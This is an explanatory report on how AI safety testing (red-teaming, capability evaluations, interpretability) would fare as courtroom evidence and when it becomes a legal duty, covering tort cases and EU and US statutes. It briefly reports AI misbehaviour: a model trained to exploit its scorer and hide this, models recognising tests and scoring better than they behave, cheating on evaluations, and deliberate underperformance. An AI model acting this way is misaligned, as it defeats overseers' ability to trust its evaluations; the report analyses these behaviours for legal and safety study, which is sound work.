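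The grader can also miss harmful outputs. If it recognises only 80% of them, the upper limit on the harmful-output rate for 3,000 independent trials rises from 0.1% to about 0.125%, or 12,500 harmful outputs in 10 million.

Real users differ from simulated ones in ways that are hard to list in advance. They talk for weeks, switch languages, upload medical records and connect the model to other software. Some are in a mental health crisis. If 1% of 3,000 test conversations involve such users, the developer has only 30 relevant trials.

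Attackers are the least like a random sample, because they keep trying until something works. In Gray Swan's November 2026 public red-teaming competition, 0.3% of attempts to break the most resistant model succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, and a real attacker also learns from each failure.

Red-teaming results also depend heavily on who does the testing. Gray Swan lists 4,508 participants who made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models. Of those attempts, 157,308 succeeded, all made by just 1,179 of the participants. A developer that chose five participants at random would have about a 22% chance of getting only people who had never broken a model, and could then truthfully report that five red-teamers found nothing.

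### What can interpretability add?

Interpretability could help with models that recognise tests, because it does not depend only on their answers. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes one of the best-known trials, carried out at Anthropic. Researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not.

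The exercise shows that investigators with deep access can find a flaw that conversation alone may miss. How much interpretability contributed is unclear, because the three teams could also search the training data. One planted flaw in one model is far too small a sample to estimate how often such audits would succeed.

Anthropic has used these methods in deciding whether to release a model. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported activity inside the model associated with recognising artificial test scenarios. When researchers suppressed some of this activity, the model behaved badly more often in some tests, so its ordinary scores had probably made it look somewhat better than it was. Anthropic weighed this alongside its other evidence and released the model. No developer is known to require that interpretability tests find no problems before every release.

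Researchers still disagree about which tools work. For years most believed that a single neuron, a small computing unit in a model, usually responds to several unrelated concepts. They therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate those concepts. In 2025 a Google DeepMind team reported that these networks did worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and gave them lower priority in its research.

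Even a tool that separated concepts cleanly would not be nearly enough to certify a model. A harmful answer may come from thousands of neurons acting together, none of which looks suspicious by itself. Researchers can sometimes show that a particular mechanism is present, but they have no established way to show that a dangerous one is absent or will stay inactive in untested conversations.

### Would a court admit the evidence?

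In American federal courts, a judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert's testimony. The main precedent is *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two children born with limb defects sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning sickness drug their mothers had taken. Their experts relied on animal studies, chemical comparisons and an unpublished reanalysis of human data. The lower courts excluded this evidence because scientists did not generally accept the method.

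The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the only test. Judges should also consider whether the method can be tested and has been, its known or potential error rate, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, and whether standards control how experts apply it. The Court said this list is flexible. The appeals court still excluded the children's experts when the case returned to it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's role to engineers and other technical experts, which would include people who test AI models.

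Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now sets the test for expert testimony in federal court. The party offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not helps the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and applies those methods reliably to the case. An amendment in December 2023 made this burden explicit. State courts have their own rules. New York courts still require that a method be generally accepted in its field, and California courts require this for new scientific techniques.

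No court is known to have decided how these factors apply to frontier AI testing. On the evidence available in December 2026, the three methods would probably rank as follows, with 1 the strongest:

| Factor | Red-teaming | Capability evaluations | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of the method | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Known error rate | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Peer review and publication | 3 | 1 | 2 |
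| General acceptance | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Capability evaluations are the best tested of these methods because outsiders have repeatedly checked them and found specific faults. Anyone can replay a successful red-team attack, but it is much harder to check the result when a red team searches for an attack and finds none. Interpretability researchers have run a few trials on models with deliberately planted flaws, which is the right kind of test, but they need many more.

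None of the methods has a satisfactory error rate. Capability evaluations rank first only because researchers have measured some of their errors, such as the 37.1% of passes that involved cheating. A judge might see that figure as a good reason to exclude a raw score, though a corrected score would be easier to defend. Red-teaming produces few false alarms if people read the harmful answers, but nobody knows how often it misses faults. For interpretability, the rates of false alarms and missed faults are both largely unknown.

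Peer review is weak throughout the field. Many important results appear first as blog posts or company reports, and InternetUA notes that most public safety data comes from developers' own evaluations. METR has released its time-horizon data, so critics can at least redo the analysis. Interpretability has a substantial academic literature, though outsiders can't repeat work on a model whose weights are secret. Red-teaming also has published research, but developers usually keep the details of individual exercises confidential, partly to avoid teaching attackers.

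Outside assessors face similar limits. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. A court could compel disclosure under a confidentiality order, but until then other scientists can't examine the reasoning.

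In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They judge that the best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and that the top two are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

Red-teaming probably ranks first on general acceptance because computer security experts have long used it, and few would dispute that a successful attack reveals a weakness. Developers also widely use capability evaluations but disagree about thresholds and elicitation. Interpretability researchers have not settled on standard tools.

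The purpose of the evidence may matter more than these rankings. A family that offers a transcript of a chatbot encouraging suicide hardly needs an expert to prove that the chatbot produced the words. A developer's expert who testifies that 3,000 clean trials make the model safe for 10 million conversations is making a much larger inference, and a judge could exclude that opinion while admitting the trial results. Hurwitz and Lu found a similar pattern with technical standards, where the outcome of a dispute often depends on whether the evidence will help or mislead jurors.

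The expert must also connect the test to the product that caused the harm. Developers often change their models, safeguards and surrounding software, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Suppose a developer tests a model in March, changes its safeguards in April, and a user is hurt in May. The developer's expert would have to explain why the March results still applied, which would be easiest if the developer had rerun the tests after the April change.

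## When does a published safety method become a duty?

A published safety method becomes a duty in practice when a court would probably find it careless to release a model without using the method, even though no statute requires it. A paper alone is usually not enough to establish that duty. A competent developer must also have had reason to know about the method, and the method must have worked well enough to justify its cost at the time.

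By this measure, red-teaming before release is probably already a duty for any company that releases a widely used model. Testing for dangerous capabilities is probably a duty for frontier developers. Interpretability is not yet a duty. No known court decision addresses any of the three, so these conclusions rest on cases about older technology, including a construction lift and an eye test.

### From a paper to a courtroom

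In the epilepsy example, a university group had published a way to simulate months of conversation in an afternoon. With invented dates, that method might become a duty like this:

| Date | Event | What it helps a plaintiff prove |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The university group publishes its method | Developers could have known about it |
| June 2027 | A second group uses it to find similar faults in other models | It works |
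| October 2027 | The cost of a full test falls from $600,000 to $60,000 | Developers could afford it |
| February 2028 | Two competitors start running the test before each release | It is practical for a business |
| At trial | An expert says that a careful developer would have run it | Omitting it was a breach |

A developer that skipped the test in February 2027 could argue that it had seen only one unconfirmed paper, but by March 2028 a developer would have little defense for skipping it. Nobody could name the day the duty began, because a jury would weigh all the evidence together.

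Publication matters because the law holds manufacturers to an expert's knowledge of their field, as in the *Borel* asbestos case. A developer can't defend itself by saying that none of its staff read the paper. But researchers publish far more methods than any company could adopt, and Choi's reasonably prudent modeller need not use research that isn't yet well established. After a successful replication, it is much harder for a developer to excuse itself by arguing that a method isn't well established.

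Use by competitors is the most persuasive evidence that a published safety method has become a duty, because it rebuts most objections about cost and practicality. *The T.J. Hooper* doesn't require such evidence, but a plaintiff without it needs much better evidence that the method works and is affordable.

The expert also needs more than a personal opinion. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond Corp.* (2001), someone was hurt while adjusting the forks on a lift truck, and the plaintiff's expert said the truck should have had powered fork positioners. The court excluded this testimony because the expert had not tested the idea and could not name any standard, publication or industry group that supported it. An expert in an AI case who can cite a paper, a replication and two competitors' test reports is in a far stronger position.

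Throughout such a case, jurors may judge the company with hindsight. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI systems, has expressed sympathy for the juror who must decide whether a company chose reasonable evaluations ten years earlier, when the field was young and messy. The law's main protection against hindsight is to make jurors judge the company by what people knew and could do at the time, so the plaintiff has to establish the date of each piece of evidence.

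### What a later standard can prove

Standards often appear after the product that hurt someone. Courts more readily accept a later standard as evidence of what was possible at the time than of what people knew.

In October 2001 a carpenter named Doyle Sappington was working on a parking garage in Kansas City from a scissor lift, a mobile platform raised to about 26 feet. He drove it backwards, and its rear wheels dropped into a hole made in the concrete floor earlier that day. The lift tipped over and he died of his injuries. Skyjack had built the lift in 1995, and in 1997 it began making one with stabilising bars that drop close to the ground and keep it upright if a wheel enters a hole. A 1999 industry standard required lifts to stay upright when driven into a hole four inches deep, and the family's expert testified that every manufacturer met it with this kind of protection.

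The trial judge excluded the expert's testimony, partly because nobody in 1995 could have followed a standard written in 1999. The Eighth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Sappington v. Skyjack, Inc.* (2008). The family argued that Skyjack could have built the 1997 lift in 1995 and that this safer lift would have stayed upright, not that Skyjack had broken a standard that did not yet exist. One competitor had fitted similar protection since 1987, and Skyjack had discussed the need for it in memos since January 1995, which supported the first claim. The 1997 lift passed the standard's test, which was at least as severe as the accident, and this supported the second. The Eighth Circuit let the family take the case to trial without finding the lift defective.

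According to Hurwitz and Lu, the Court of Appeals of Mississippi ruled in *Fillingane v. Siemens Energy & Automation* (2002) that an electrical engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974. The trial judge had also refused to let the plaintiffs' expert testify about 1974, because the expert had been about ten years old then.

The distinction makes sense because steel bars that a factory could fit in 1997 would have worked just as well in 1995, whereas publishing a standard can itself spread the knowledge in it. To prove earlier knowledge, a plaintiff needs older evidence, such as a committee draft, a conference paper or an internal memo like Skyjack's.

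Suppose a standards body publishes a test for long chatbot conversations in 2029, and a model released in 2027 has harmed someone. The standard could help prove that the developer was able to run such a test in 2027, but not that it should have known to run one. A negligence claim requires proof of both. The plaintiffs in *Sappington* had an easier case because their claim was for strict liability.

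It may also be harder to prove that an AI test was feasible in the past. If a 2029 test uses a 2029 model to play the user, no developer could have run it in 2027. Hurwitz and Lu expect disputes over timing to become routine because AI systems change quickly.

Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove negligence or a defect. The plaintiff may use it to prove that the improvement was feasible, if the defendant disputes that. So if a developer adds the long-conversation test after a death, the family can't use the addition to prove negligence, but may use it to rebut a claim that the test was impossible.

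### The eye test

The best-known American decision that made a test a legal duty concerned glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. Barbara Helling first saw the ophthalmologists Thomas Carey and Robert Laughlin in 1959 for short-sightedness. From 1963 she returned repeatedly with eye trouble, which they blamed on her contact lenses. In October 1968 Carey measured the pressure in her eyes for the first time and found glaucoma. She was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision. Carey thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

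In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington held ophthalmologists negligent as a matter of law for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma. Experts on both sides had agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients that young, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease, and the jury had found for the doctors. The court reversed that result, leaving only the damages to decide. The majority reasoned that the test was simple, cheap and harmless and would certainly have detected the disease, and that the one patient in 25,000 deserved the same protection as patients over 40.

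Justice Utter agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He believed the court was in effect imposing something close to strict liability.

Critics said the court had misunderstood the test. Peizer (1975), in *Physicians and Surgeons*, reported ophthalmologists' objections that the test can scratch the cornea, that high eye pressure does not always mean glaucoma, and that low pressure does not rule it out. Campos-Outcalt and Carmichael (1981), in *New Perspectives on Glaucoma Screening*, wrote that only about one in ten people with raised pressure had glaucoma. They thought pressure screening was justified only alongside a test of the patient's field of vision.

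False alarms are a bigger problem when a disease is rare. The Incidental Economist's *Screening* quotes an example from Steven Woolf and Russell Harris, in which a test detects 90% of cases and clears 96% of healthy people. If 6 people in 1,000 have the disease, about 40 healthy people will test positive, and 88% of the positive results will be wrong.

Peizer also thought the court had paid too little attention to how small the risk was. A Wisconsin court had recently found a 1% chance of a bad drug reaction too remote to make a doctor liable, and that risk was 250 times as high as Helling's. If a one-in-25,000 risk was enough for liability, doctors might protect themselves by giving every patient every cheap, harmless test, from blood counts to electrocardiograms.

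A rare harm can still justify a cheap test. Suppose the pressure test costs $10, severe loss of sight counts as a $1 million harm, and the test catches every case early enough to prevent it. The expected benefit is $1 million divided by 25,000, or $40 per patient, so doctors should give the test. If it also wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, and each of them needs $500 of further examination, the cost rises to about $35 per patient, and the test is still just worth giving. But if it also catches only 80% of cases, the benefit falls to $32 and the test is no longer worth its cost. The opinion contains no estimate of false alarms or missed cases.

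Washington's legislature passed a statute in 1975 to undo *Helling*, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that the rule survived. Other states have not followed it, according to the law firm Brandon J. Broderick. *Helling* may still have changed practice well beyond Washington. *Cost and quality implications of changes in tonometry use by optometrists* (Ruskiewicz, Godio and colleagues, 1983) measured an increase in eye-pressure tests on patients under 40 at centres in Pennsylvania and Maryland, and cited evidence of a similar change nationwide. It reported that the increase might have raised costs, and found no strong sign that it had improved care. AI developers would have even more reason to react to a ruling from a single state, since they usually sell the same model in all fifty.

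A court that makes a particular test compulsory also risks making the law hard to update. Peizer compares *Helling* with a 1927 opinion in which Holmes wrote that drivers must stop, look and listen at railway crossings, and perhaps get out of the car. Seven years later, Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be futile or dangerous, and urged caution in making such rules without experience to support them. A ruling that every developer must run a named AI benchmark would probably become outdated faster than Holmes's rule, because new models can saturate a benchmark within months. A jury verdict that one developer tested too little would leave later courts more room to decide differently.

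### How good does a test have to be?

The Hand formula can show how many dangers a test must catch before reasonable care requires it. Let *p* be the probability that a model has a dangerous fault, *L* the loss the fault would cause, *s* the test's sensitivity and *C* its cost. If the developer fixes every fault it finds, the test prevents an expected loss of *p* × *s* × *L*. Omitting it is negligent when

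*C* < *p* × *s* × *L*.

In the earlier example, a model had a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion harm, and the extra testing cost $5 million. The expected harm is $20 million, so the testing breaks even when *s* is $5 million ÷ $20 million, or 25%. A test that misses 70% of dangerous faults would still be worth running, because it catches the other 30%. A developer therefore can't justify skipping a test merely by showing that it is unreliable.

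False alarms raise the threshold. If the test wrongly flags a share *f* of safe models, and each false alarm costs *F* in delays and unnecessary safeguards, the condition becomes

*C* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F* < *p* × *s* × *L*.

Suppose the test flags 10% of safe models and each false alarm costs $30 million. That adds about $3 million to the expected cost and raises the threshold from 25% to 40%. If the test flags half of all safe models, the threshold rises to 99%, which almost no real test could meet.

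With these figures, 10 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. A test with a sensitivity of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 10% flags 5 of them and 99 of the 990 safe models, so 95% of its alarms are false. The test is still worth running because it prevents $10 million of expected harm per model for about $8 million. The critics' argument about rarity is weaker here than in medicine because one missed fault can do so much damage.

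Two other adjustments help the developer. If its repairs work only half the time, the basic threshold doubles from 25% to 50%. And a new method should be credited only with faults that the developer's other tests would miss. Suppose the existing tests find 60% of dangerous faults and a new method finds half of the rest. The new method adds 20 percentage points, which is below the basic 25% threshold, so the developer could omit it.

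The sensitivity of current tests on frontier models is unknown, so a plaintiff's expert may struggle to show that a missing test was worth its cost. Measuring a test's sensitivity could remove that difficulty. Suppose researchers plant one dangerous fault in each of 40 models and the test finds 20 of the faults. The estimated sensitivity is 50%, and the true figure is probably at least a third, even allowing for the small sample. The expert can now tell a jury that the test clears the 25% threshold, so the measurement has in effect created the duty, even though the test is no better or cheaper than before. If the test had found only 4 of the 40 faults, the study would have helped every developer that didn't use the test.

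The defence would reply that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. This objection is fair, but it is harder to argue to a jury than the claim that nobody knows whether the method works.

### Which methods are already duties?

Of the published safety methods, red-teaming has the strongest case for becoming a duty. Developers have known about it for years, successful attacks prove that it can find real faults, and leading companies publish the results of their own exercises. Hurwitz and Lu mention it as a practice that courts might treat as evidence of what was feasible, even where no formal standard covers the risk. It also costs little compared with the possible harm. A fault with a 1% chance of causing $100 million in losses has an expected cost of $1 million, so a $200,000 exercise needs only a one-in-five chance of finding it to cover its cost.

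A company that released a widely used chatbot without any red-teaming would probably be negligent. How much red-teaming it must do is less certain. A court would struggle to set a minimum number of hours or attempts, but a jury could easily find it careless to ignore a well-known type of attack or to hire testers with no record of breaking models.

Testing for dangerous capabilities is probably a duty for frontier developers, because the possible losses are so large that even a weak test is worthwhile. If a model has a 0.1% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe, a $5 million evaluation needs to find only 2.5% of the dangers to justify its cost. Most of the companies in METR's comparison also set capability thresholds, and a company has to test a model to know whether it has crossed one. A frontier developer that released a model without checking its abilities in biology and hacking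 would have a very weak defence.

It is less clear that developers must try to draw out a model's full capabilities. Some companies don't promise this, and experts disagree about how much effort is enough. A plaintiff would have a stronger argument if the developer skipped an easy precaution, such as testing the model with tools that ordinary users can add. The developer must also act on the results, because testing alone doesn't prevent harm.

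Developers do not yet have a general duty to use interpretability methods. They know about the methods and have the necessary access to their own models, but the methods' sensitivity is unknown, so an expert could not honestly tell a jury whether they catch 5% or 50% of problems. Anthropic's use of these methods in a release decision shows that they are practical for at least one company, but it is weak evidence of how much harm they prevent.

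A narrower duty could arise sooner for a developer that already has a working tool. The developer can apply it to a new model with little extra effort, so using it might be justified even if it misses many faults. The argument is strongest when the developer's own tests show that the model recognises evaluations, because a check of the model's internals may then find faults that more test conversations would miss. If the check finds a warning sign, the developer can't ignore it just because the science is young. A blind trial on a few dozen models could make the general duty much easier to prove if a second laboratory successfully repeated it.

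### Small developers, open weights and private access

Having less money does not lower a small developer's standard of care, but the developer may need to do less testing because a model with few users usually puts less at risk. Suppose the long-conversation test costs $60,000, and the fault it is meant to detect would cause expected losses of $20 million in a large company's model and $20,000 in a small company's. Only the large company has to run the test. This argument fails if the small developer's model could help someone make a biological weapon, since a single user could cause a catastrophe.

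Many small developers adapt a model that another company has already tested. They could probably rely on those tests for behaviour they had no reason to think their changes affected. But additional training can weaken a model's safeguards, so a careful developer would at least repeat the important safety tests afterwards.

Testing before release matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't recall the copies. The developer should also expect someone to remove the safeguards, so it should test the model without them. OpenAI ran a similar test before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, training versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. A plaintiff could use this as evidence that the precaution was practical, at least for a large company.

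Kierans and colleagues would hold developers responsible for misuse too. They cite nuclear power as a precedent, where operators with inadequate security remain liable for harm caused by third parties. But nuclear power has its own liability regime, so the comparison works better as an argument for changing AI law than as a description of it.

Some methods require access to a model's weights or training data. The company that trained the model has both, so it can't use lack of access as an excuse. A company that uses the model through an online service can't inspect the model's internal workings, so reasonable care would not require it to. But a jury might find it careless not to ask the supplier for test results.

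A published method may also be unusable because its inventors keep part of it secret. If a laboratory reports that it caught a dangerous fault but withholds the code and data, its competitors know that the fault exists but not how to find it. They might then have a duty to look for the fault by other means, but they would have no duty to use the secret method until the laboratory shared it or someone else worked it out. The kill switch in *Boatland* was similarly unavailable while its inventor waited for a patent.

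### Methods published after release

A developer is not negligent for failing to use a test that did not exist when it released a model, but what it learns later can create a new duty. Under section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a seller must warn people after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would do so. This duty applies only if the seller has reason to know of a substantial risk, the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning, and the seller can identify and effectively reach the people who need the warning and are unlikely to know of the risk already.

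A chatbot company can often meet these conditions easily, because it can display a message to every user. A developer that has posted weights online may not know who is running the model, though it can put a warning on the download page.

Courts have differed on whether a manufacturer must warn customers about dangers it learns of after a sale. Massachusetts recognised this duty in *Vassallo*. In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the plaintiffs argued that the manufacturer Will-Burt should have warned the broadcaster WABG about its masts after learning of five or six deaths by electrocution. The trial court applied Mississippi law and dismissed all their claims in 2002.

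A seller may have a duty to warn about known risks without having a duty to look for new ones. Courts have traditionally required drug companies to keep testing and monitoring their products after sale. For most other products, the duty to warn arises when the seller receives new information about a risk. Courts have not yet decided which approach fits AI models.

The developer of a hosted model may have to keep testing it in any case, because it supplies the model every day. Suppose the developer released the epilepsy chatbot in January 2027 and still doesn't run the long-conversation test after two competitors adopt it in February 2028. A user dies in June 2028. Her family can bring an ordinary negligence claim, arguing that the developer was careless to keep offering the model in June 2028 without running the test. They don't have to argue that the original release was careless.

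Under the Restatement, a seller need not recall a product unless a statute or regulator requires it, but a seller that begins a recall voluntarily must carry it out with reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues draw on cybersecurity to argue for a broader approach that includes continuing monitoring and a duty on developers to patch faults. That approach suits hosted models, because the developer can correct the model for everyone at once. A company that knew about a dangerous fault and had a tested repair ready would find it hard to justify not using it. An open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version and urge people to switch.

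## Which testing duties have legislatures and standards bodies written down?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable AI models to test them with state-of-the-art methods. California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to publish their own safety frameworks. None of these laws lists the tests a developer must run, and none appears to let an injured person sue over a violation. These laws can still matter in a damages case, because courts sometimes treat violating a safety rule as proof of negligence and following it as evidence of care.

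### Europe's state-of-the-art requirement

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must carry out and document adversarial testing, which includes red-teaming. Recital 114, part of the act's preamble, calls for this testing particularly before the model first goes on the market, and allows either the provider or independent outsiders to do it.

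The act does not define "state of the art". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice." In the Code, "best practice" means the methods that providers of general-purpose AI models accept as best. The Code is voluntary, and independent experts drafted it to help companies comply with the act.

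A developer therefore can't meet the standard just by testing as much as its competitors do. Hand reached a similar result in *The T.J. Hooper* after the barges had sunk, whereas the Code establishes in advance that custom is not enough. Its preamble accepts a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. Since today's tests rarely prove that a danger is absent, this exception will mostly help developers of weaker models.

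Neither the act nor the Code explains how to decide which methods are at the forefront. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), a memo written with an Oxford research group, proposes that a method qualify if developers can feasibly adopt it, its benefits are proportionate to its burden, and outsiders can verify that it works. The memo also proposes that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, keep a register of qualifying methods. Without a register, a developer and the AI Office could disagree about whether a six-month-old preprint has already changed the legal requirement.

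### How the Code tries to make tests better

The Code contains much more detail about the quality of testing than any of the American statutes. Companies that sign it agree, among other things, to:

- design evaluations that are reproducible and whose results say something about behaviour outside the test;
- draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could, while minimising the chance that the model deliberately underperforms;
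- give testers enough time, with at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks;
- give testers suitable access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards;
- use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has searched and found nobody suitable.

The company must also send the AI Office a report on each model, including at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples are far too few to estimate how often a model misbehaves, but they could reveal a badly designed question or a grader that misses obvious harm.

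These commitments address several of the weaknesses in current testing. For example, every signatory of the Code has to draw out a model's full capabilities, which only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared promised to do. The 20-day figure could also help a plaintiff. If a model harmed a child and its developer had tested it for only a week, the family could compare that week with the figure in an official document, at least if the model was released after the Code's publication in July 2025.

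The Code is less useful for injuries to individual users. It makes every signatory assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks and consider a list of examples that includes public mental health. But a chatbot that persuades one woman to stop taking her epilepsy drug may not create a systemic risk, even though it causes her the kind of serious harm that tort law deals with.

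Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the act. Under Article 55, a company may instead follow a harmonised European standard, once one exists, and regulators will then presume that it complies with the duties the standard covers. A company that does neither must show the Commission that its own approach is adequate.

### Who enforces Article 55?

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, in serious cases, ask the company to withdraw it. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A recent amendment postponed the act's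 main rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but not these powers.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but dates them to 1 September. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* places them in August, as Mätzler does.

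*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are harder to monitor. It also describes an open letter from The Future Society and others, who object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and want the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results itself. There is no known fine under Article 55 so far.

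Article 55 gives injured people no claim for damages. A European victim would normally sue under national law. The 2024 product liability directive may help the victim if the developer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers companies that train frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the statutory text quoted by METR. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

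SB 53 requires developers to disclose the tests they chose and penalises them for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less testing. A company that promises twenty evaluations and runs nineteen has violated the statute, while a company that promises two and runs both may not have, even though it tested far less.

The state attorney general can seek a civil penalty for violations, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Injured people cannot collect it. The maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Amendments also excused false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures. Only a state office receives summaries of those assessments, in confidence.

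A developer has little reason to run a $5 million evaluation to avoid a $1 million penalty, but much more reason if it could face a large damages award. Tort law may therefore do more than the statute to make developers keep their promises.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Developers still choose their own tests. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The pending bill would have allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Only the state can enforce the Act, not injured people.

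Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is similar to California's law, but it adds an audit requirement. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An audit could reveal that a company never ran a test it had promised, but it might not reveal that a test was poor unless the auditor also judged the quality of the science. Like the other two state laws, SB 315 does not appear to give injured people a right to sue.

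| Law | Enforceable from | Who chooses the tests? | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2026 | The developer, but they must reflect the state of the art | Usually, for companies that sign the Code |
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The developer | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | The developer | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | The developer | Annual audit from 2028 |

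### What do the NIST and ISO standards specify?

The best-known AI standards mostly describe how to manage testing and leave the choice of tests to the company. NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, has four parts, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Under Measure, an organisation selects suitable metrics, documents its test sets and regularly evaluates the system for safety. The framework doesn't name a benchmark for biological weapons or set a limit on harmful answers. A 2024 supplement on generative AI covers twelve kinds of risk and recommends red-teaming, but it sets no pass marks either.

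NIST's newer guidance is more useful for judging whether someone ran a test properly. In January 2026 NIST published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. A February report on statistical methods distinguishes a model's score on a fixed set of questions from its likely score on the wider range of similar questions. A lawyer could use that distinction to cross-examine an expert who treats 3,000 variations of 30 scenarios as 3,000 independent trials. A court could not determine from the guidance whether the developer should have chosen a different benchmark.

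ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system. A company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records, audit itself and correct problems, and an outside body can certify that it does so. Because the certificate applies to the organisation's processes, it is evidence that a developer had an orderly way of deciding what to test, but a certified company can still run an evaluation that misses most dangers.

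Hurwitz and Lu say AI is in a "pre-standard phase" and expect courts to rely little on formal AI standards until professionals widely use them.

Even a standard that prescribes no test can affect a trial. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a fatal crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance system, the company wanted to cite an engineering standard that classifies levels of driving automation. It argued that its system was at a level where the driver must always supervise. The plaintiffs tried to exclude the standard as unfairly prejudicial, but the judge allowed it. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

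### Can breaking a rule prove negligence?

Under negligence per se, a court can treat the violation of a safety statute as a breach of the duty of care, so the plaintiff doesn't have to persuade the jury that a reasonable person would have followed the rule. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that someone who drove a buggy at night without the lights required by law was negligent, and that jurors could not excuse him. The plaintiff doesn't need a right to sue under the statute, because the claim is still an ordinary negligence claim.

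The doctrine applies only if the statute was meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that happened, and the violation caused that harm. Courts are more likely to apply it to specific rules, such as a requirement to carry lights, than to general instructions to be safe. States differ on the effect of a violation. In California, it creates a presumption of negligence that the defendant can rebut.

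The family of a teenager who died after talking to a chatbot would have trouble using SB 53 this way, because their loss is not the kind of harm the statute aims to prevent. SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The victims of an AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would have a better argument.

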